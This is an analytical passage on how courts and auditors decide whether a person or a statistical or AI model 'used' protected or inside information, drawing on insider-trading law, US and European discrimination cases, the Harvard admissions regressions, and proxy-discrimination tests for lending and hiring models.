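Courts have faced the same difficulty in insider-trading cases. American law forbids company insiders to trade "on the basis of" important information that the public doesn't have. In the 1990s, courts disagreed about whether the government had to prove that insiders used the information or only that they had it. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), an appeals court favored the second view, remarking that "material information can not lay idle in the human brain".

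In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), by contrast, the appeals court required proof that the insider used the inside information. Richard Adler, a director of an electronics company, had sold shares before bad news became public, but offered evidence that he had planned to sell before he learned of it. The court held that if an insider trades while possessing inside information, a court should strongly infer that the insider used it. The insider can rebut this presumption with evidence that the information made no difference.

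The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1, which defines a trade as "on the basis of" inside information if the trader was aware of the information at the time. The SEC doesn't have to show that the information affected the decision. But traders have a defense if, before they learned the information, they had made a binding contract, given instructions to someone else, or adopted a written plan that fixed the trades. A company also has a defense if the person who decided on the trade was unaware of the information and the company had reasonable policies to keep it from the people who trade.

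These defenses depend on order and separation, which outsiders can check from records without determining what went on in the trader's mind. People could still adopt a plan just before they expected bad news, so the SEC added waiting periods in 2022. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days before trading under a new plan.

Models can hold information that has no effect on their output, so the remark in *Teicher* is false of them, though it may be a fair description of people. There is less reason to treat awareness as a substitute for use with models than with people, because researchers can at least try to measure a model's use of information directly.

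### How the legal tests match the technical notions

| Legal test | Closest technical notion | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (Rule 10b5-1) | Access | A person is aware of a fact or isn't, while access depends on the class of methods that recovers it |
| But-for cause | Dependence of the decision | A court asks about one person's decision and chooses what to hold fixed by legal argument |
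| Motivating factor | Influence on a score or an intermediate step, which need not change the decision | The law asks about a person's motive |
| Independent source (*Kastigar*) | Absence of the information and everything derived from it | The finished model can't establish it, so the proof has to come from records |

Employment law doesn't treat awareness as use. An interviewer usually knows a candidate's sex, and in *Price Waterhouse* Justice O'Connor objected to any rule that would shift the burden of proof to employers merely because they were aware of it. Finding sex in a hiring model's activations with a probe is therefore far from enough to prove disparate treatment. Finding inside information in a trading firm's model could matter much more because Rule 10b5-1 concerns awareness, although the rule refers to a person's awareness and doesn't mention probes or activations.

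The motivating-factor test is hard to translate into a measurement. Quantitative input influence, as Datta, Sen and Zick define it for decisions, counts only decisions that change, so it would miss the 5 points that Lee lost. An auditor could detect them by measuring the effect on the score instead. In a neural network, the equivalent might be a small change to an internal quantity that doesn't affect the decision, and it is unclear how large that change must be for a court to call it a factor.

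The legal test fits models worst on intent, because disparate treatment requires intent and a model has none. If an employer writes a rule that refers to sex, *Bostock* makes intent easy to establish, because anyone who applies the rule intends to treat people differently by sex. But suppose an employer buys a language model that gives women lower scores, and nobody at the company knows. A paired test would show that decisions depend on sex, but not that anyone intended this. The employer's legal position would presumably be worse if it kept using the model after an audit revealed the problem.

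British law is stricter, because it doesn't require a discriminatory motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife got in free. The council aimed to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated, because the man would have got in free but for his sex. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the Lords added that someone can discriminate on racial grounds without being conscious of it. Under these decisions, evidence that a model's output depends on sex or race comes much closer to proving discrimination.

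A decision-maker can also intend to discriminate while using a model that doesn't depend on the race field, like the lender that picks, from 100 models trained without race, the one that rejects the most Black applicants. The Supreme Court may soon make such intent easier or harder to prove. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a challenge to a race-neutral admissions policy for selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The justices will consider whether a group that says such a policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

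## How courts treat neutral criteria that stand in for a protected attribute

American courts ask why a decision-maker chose a criterion that tracks race or sex without mentioning either. In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a suburb of Chicago refused to rezone land for racially integrated, low-income housing. The Supreme Court held that an unequal effect on racial groups does not by itself violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The challengers had to prove a discriminatory purpose, which they failed to do. The guarantee binds governments but not private lenders.

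Courts look for discriminatory purpose in circumstantial evidence. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), from a case now before the Court, lists the main kinds: the background of the decision, the events that led up to it, departures from normal procedure, what the decision-makers said, and how unequal the effect was. The effect is rarely stark enough to prove the purpose without other evidence.

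*Feeney* (1979) defines discriminatory purpose. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil-service exam ahead of every non-veteran. Helen Feeney got the second-highest score on one exam, but the preference put her sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and the legislature knew this. The Court upheld the law anyway, because a government has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

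This counterfactual test applies to whoever chose the rule. Here, the question is whether the legislature would still have adopted the preference if it had not disadvantaged women. A lender that uses a program to choose its model can apply the same test by rerunning the program without the race data. If the program then picks a different model, the race data affected the choice.

Some neutral criteria have so little use apart from singling out a protected group that a court can presume this was their purpose. The Supreme Court gave an example in 1993: "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews."

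### The Harvard admissions statistics

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) sued Harvard in 2014. Harvard acknowledged that it gave some Black and Hispanic applicants an advantage because of their race, but denied that it treated Asian Americans worse than white applicants. The denial was a claim of non-use, and both sides hired economists to test it with Harvard's data.

Peter Arcidiacono, for SFFA, and David Card, for Harvard, both used logistic regression. In simplified form, the model is

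log-odds of admission = α + β × (Asian American) + γ × (control variables)

The controls include grades, test scores and ratings by the admissions office. If β is zero, an Asian American and a white applicant with the same controls have the same chance of admission. If β is negative, the Asian American applicant has a lower chance.

The economists disagreed about which applicants and controls to include. Arcidiacono left out recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other favored groups, while Card kept them in. Card also controlled for the personal rating, a score admissions officers gave for qualities such as courage and kindness, and found no statistically significant penalty against Asian Americans overall. Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than white applicants on average, and Arcidiacono left the rating out, arguing that it was itself biased. In a later paper, Arcidiacono,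 Kinsler and Ransom estimated that Asian Americans would have been admitted at a 19% higher rate without the penalty. Adding the personal rating to their model reduced the penalty by less than half, so the rating was not the only source of the disagreement.

Two imaginary colleges show why the choice of controls matters so much. Both admit applicants whose test score plus personal rating is high enough.

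- At the first college, Asian American and white applicants have equally good personal qualities on average, but the staff subtract one point from every Asian American's rating.
- At the second, the staff rate everyone accurately, and the Asian Americans who happen to apply have personal qualities one point lower on average.

If everything else is the same, the two colleges produce identical data on race, test scores, ratings and admissions. A regression that controls for the rating shows no penalty at either college, which hides the use of race at the first, where the rating is tainted. A regression that omits the rating shows a penalty at both, which wrongly suggests that the second college uses race, even though its rating is legitimate. More data of the same kind would not show which college uses race.

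Evidence from outside the regression can help. SFFA pointed out that alumni who had interviewed the applicants in person rated Asian Americans about as highly as white applicants. The trial judge thought that letters from teachers and counselors might explain the admissions office's lower ratings, and ruled for Harvard in 2019. An appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court held Harvard's program unlawful in 2023, but it based its ruling on Harvard's acknowledged use of race, so it did not have to decide which regression was right.

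A lender can make the same mistake with its own model by reporting that Black and white applicants with the same internal risk grade get loans at the same rate. If race or a proxy for it went into the grade, the comparison hides the influence of race that the auditor is looking for.

### Why these tests need assumptions

Both economists were testing conditional independence, which here means that race doesn't help predict admission once the controls are known. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that no test of conditional independence can work in general when the variables are continuous. If a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the true relationship between the controls and the other variables, then it also detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time. This holds however strong the dependence is and however large the sample.

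The reason is similar to the trick with salaries in Chockler and Halpern's example, where a bank hid gender in the last digit. Suppose a lender uses an applicant's income and estimated probability of being Black. Now imagine a second lender whose income figures have many decimal places, and the last ones happen to encode that probability. The second lender reads everything from the income figure, so its decisions are independent of the probability given exact income. But its data look almost the same as the first lender's. A test that must nearly always clear the second lender will therefore nearly always clear the first. (A court that understood the second lender's code would probably not clear either of them.)

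Analysts avoid this problem by assuming that decisions change smoothly with the controls, which lets them compare people with similar incomes. This assumption about the lender is often reasonable, but the lender's lawyers can dispute it.

Shah and Peters also proposed a test that needs only fairly accurate predictions. The analyst uses the controls to predict race and the decision separately, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each applicant. If the decision is independent of race given the controls, these products should average about zero.

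The converse does not hold. The masked bank from the earlier example makes offers to high-interest applicants in white areas and low-interest applicants in Black ones. Suppose the analyst controls for interest, and half of each interest group is white. The best prediction of both race and the decision is then 1/2 for every applicant. The product of the two errors is +1/4 for each high-interest applicant and −1/4 for each low-interest one. If the interest groups are equally large, the products average to zero, even though race determines every decision once interest is known. An analyst who looked at each interest group separately would see that the decisions depend on race.

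### The Montgomery County case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court took a case about four selective middle-school programs in Montgomery County, Maryland. In 2016 a consultant reported large racial disparities in the programs and recommended new admissions criteria. The district began to compare pupils' test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. It also considered whether pupils already had equally strong classmates at their local school.

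According to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Asian American pupils in the county are concentrated in a few high-performing schools, so both criteria worked against them. Their share of invitations to one science program fell from 45.6% in the three years before the change to 31.5% in the three years after. The association, a group of parents, sued in 2020.

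By then the district was replacing these criteria with a lottery. To enter it, pupils must score at or above the 85th percentile among pupils at schools with similar poverty levels. The parents calculate that pupils from the richest schools had to score at the 93rd percentile of the whole district to enter the science lottery, while those from the poorest had to score at the 60th. The Montgomery County Board of Education replies that it adopted the lottery because the pandemic made an in-person exam impractical, and that it does not use race in the draw. In the lottery's first year, the Asian American share fell in two of the programs and rose in the other two.

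The trial court dismissed the parents' case in 2022 because the Asian American share of the pupils selected was not below their share of the applicants. In 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia upheld the dismissal under its 2023 decision in *Coalition for TJ*. That case concerned Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia, which had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for pupils from every middle school. Evaluators did not see applicants' names or race. Asian Americans had received 65% to 75% of offers in the previous five years. In the first year of the new policy, they received 54.36% of offers and made up 48.59% of applicants.

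The trial court in the Virginia case found discrimination after comparing Asian Americans' new share of admission offers with their share in earlier years. The appeals court instead compared it with their share of the applicant pool. According to Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia Offers Controversial and Seemingly Dubious* (2023), challengers had to show that Asian Americans faced "proportionally more difficulty in securing admission" than other groups. Asian Americans received offers at 1.12 times the average rate, compared with 0.94 times for white applicants. The appeals court also found no discriminatory intent and, as the law firm LCW notes, described the process as fully race-blind.

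Neither comparison answers the question in *Feeney*. Comparing with earlier years treats the old exam as the neutral standard, and comparing with the applicant pool assumes that a fair process would produce equal success rates. To establish use, one would have to know which policy the board would have adopted if it had been indifferent to race. Withholding applicants' names from evaluators doesn't reveal that either, because the alleged use of race came earlier, in the choice of criteria.

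The applicant-pool test could also excuse deliberate discrimination. Justice Alito objected that it lets officials discriminate against any group that still outperforms the others. If a public agency ran the masked bank, its equal offer rates would satisfy the test, and a court would never ask why the agency had chosen those zip codes. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that evidence of an unconstitutional motive should instead shift the burden of proof to the government. Somin discloses that his wife was one of the lawyers for the parents in *Coalition for TJ*.

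Other appeals courts have been more willing to look at motive. In a New York case, the number of Asian Americans admitted to selective high schools rose in some years after the challenged policy took effect. The court let the claim continue because a policy that excludes individuals for their race does not become lawful just because the group's total did not fall. A court reviewing Philadelphia's admissions took a similar view in 2026. The Maryland board argues that the courts do not really disagree, because all of them require some kind of unequal effect. It reads *Coalition for TJ* as holding only that a drop in a single year was not enough.

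The Supreme Court's docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that the appeal is limited to whether challengers must show an aggregate disparate impact on a group "relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents' brief is due on December 10 and the board's on January 19, 2027.

If the parents win, they will still have to make a plausible case about motive, and the trial court has already found their allegations about the lottery too weak. Motive can be hard to prove even with damaging statements. The board cites *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), about the government's decision to end protected immigration status for Haitians. Officials had openly disparaged Haiti and its people, but the Supreme Court thought the challengers were unlikely to prove that race was a motivating factor, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation.

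### Federal enforcement since 2025

In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance to organizations that receive federal money. It describes an unlawful proxy as a neutral criterion that an organization intentionally uses as a substitute for race, sex or another protected attribute. Its examples include requirements for "lived experience" or "cultural competence", recruitment from places chosen for their racial makeup, and essays about overcoming obstacles, if the purpose is to favor certain groups.

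The department has since applied this idea to universities. In August, it accused Duke Law School of using personal essays and first-generation college status as stand-ins for race, according to ABC News' *Justice Department says Duke Law School illegally considered race in admissions* (2026). It had recently made findings against the medical schools at Yale and the University of California, Los Angeles, and in June it announced investigations of 15 others. Duke said it was reviewing the department's letter and was committed to following the law in a way consistent with its academic mission.

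The evidence against Duke was partly statistical. Black and Hispanic applicants were much more likely to get in than white and Asian applicants with the same academic credentials. In 2024 and 2025, rejected white and Asian applicants had a higher median admissions-test score than admitted Black applicants.

These figures show that the school considered something besides academic credentials, but not that it was race. The comparison leaves out essays and family background, which Duke could argue are legitimate reasons to admit someone and which the department regards as tainted. This disagreement resembles the one about Harvard's personal rating. The department could learn more by checking whether first-generation status helped white and Asian applicants as much as it helped Black applicants. If it helped only Black applicants, the school was probably using race directly. If it helped everyone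 equally, the case would depend on why the school adopted the criterion.

Proof of use has mattered more for lenders since Regulation B changed in July 2026. Under the older doctrine, if a model rejected more Black than white applicants, the lender had to show a legitimate business need that a less unequal method could not meet. The borrower did not have to prove why the lender had chosen the model.

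The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued in October to reverse this change and two others in the new rule. According to Rouzer, the other two narrow a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and prohibit certain lending programs meant to address racial and other disparities. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Employees can still bring such claims because Congress wrote them into Title VII.

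Relying on intent can reward lenders for not testing their models for proxies. A lender that finds a proxy and keeps it has created evidence of a deliberate choice, whereas one that never ran the test can more easily say that it didn't know.

### Choosing the model with the weakest proxies

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) proposes a test that does not depend on intent. If two models achieve a lawful goal equally well, the organization should use the one with less "total proxy power", meaning the extent to which a protected attribute indirectly explains the outcome. For instance, if applicants' college majors correlated with sex and an employer's model predicted profit just as accurately without them, the employer would have to remove majors from the model.

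Fagan would usually leave it to the plaintiff to find the better model, provided the organization shares its test data. Courts could also set a threshold, perhaps 5%, below which differences in proxy power would not matter, since small differences may only reflect the measurement method.

Fagan describes two ways to measure proxy power. The first multiplies the strength of each variable's correlation with race by its importance for explaining the outcome, then sums the products. The second adds race to the finished model and records the increase in R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains.

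These two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose income and debts are unrelated to race and explain 65% of the variation in repayment, and race would explain another 5%. Lender A adds zip code, which matches race exactly in its segregated city. Lender B adds length of employment, which is unrelated to race and explains a different 5%.

| | Lender A (zip code) | Lender B (length of employment) |
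|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 70% | 70% |
| Correlation times importance | 5% | 0% |
| Increase when race is added | 0% | 5% |

Lender A does better on the second measure, even though its model is the one with the proxy, because its zip-code column already contains everything that race could add. Fagan warns that either measure can be inaccurate, but this error is systematic, since a better proxy gets a lower score. A court that adopted the test would do better with the first measure, though it examines variables separately and can miss proxies that reveal race only in combination.

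The test also requires a measurable goal. Lenders can measure repayment, but Harvard said that it wanted to train future leaders and promote a robust marketplace of ideas, and no one can say whether two admissions models do this equally well. In lending, the test's legal basis has also weakened, because Regulation B has since dropped the disparate-impact doctrine from which Fagan derived the duty to use a less discriminatory model.

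### Direct discrimination by proxy in Europe

European law has dealt with inferred attributes since the early days of automated selection. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to choose applicants for interview. Its developer had adjusted it until it reproduced the human selectors' decisions (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). It did so by lowering the scores of women and applicants it classified as non-Caucasian. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally.

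This was an easy case because the program contained an explicit penalty. With a neutral criterion, much depends on whether the court treats the discrimination as direct or indirect. An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim through proportionate means, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination, apart from specific exceptions.

Using a neutral criterion can count as direct discrimination if the criterion is tied closely enough to a protected attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion about a benefits plan in 1976, reasoning that the people who are not pregnant include women as well as men. Congress overrode that decision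 two years later.

Datta and colleagues' measure of association requires two attributes to predict each other. It would therefore give pregnancy a low score as a proxy for sex, because knowing a person's sex does not reveal whether they are pregnant, even though pregnancy reveals sex. European law, however, treats pregnancy as one of the clearest proxies for sex. The veterans' preference in *Feeney* would probably count as indirect rather than direct discrimination in Europe, because a small number of veterans were women. Massachusetts would then have had to justify the preference even without evidence of a hostile motive.

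Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in 2023 that more algorithmic bias counts as direct discrimination than lawyers usually assume. If a model learns to rely on a feature that is inextricably linked to sex, the employer can be liable even if nobody intended to discriminate, much as the council in *James v Eastleigh* was liable for using pension age. The employer could not defend the model by showing that it was accurate.

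Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues turned this argument into a two-part test in 2024. The claimant would have to show that a feature can act as a proxy for the protected attribute, and that the model actually uses that feature. The first part resembles a question about access, and the second a question about dependence.

It is hard to decide how closely a neutral criterion must track a protected attribute to count as a stand-in for it. According to press reports in 2018, Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Nearly everyone with that phrase on a résumé is a woman, but a man who had coached a women's team could lose points for the same word. A court would have to decide whether such exceptions prevent the word from counting as a stand-in for sex.
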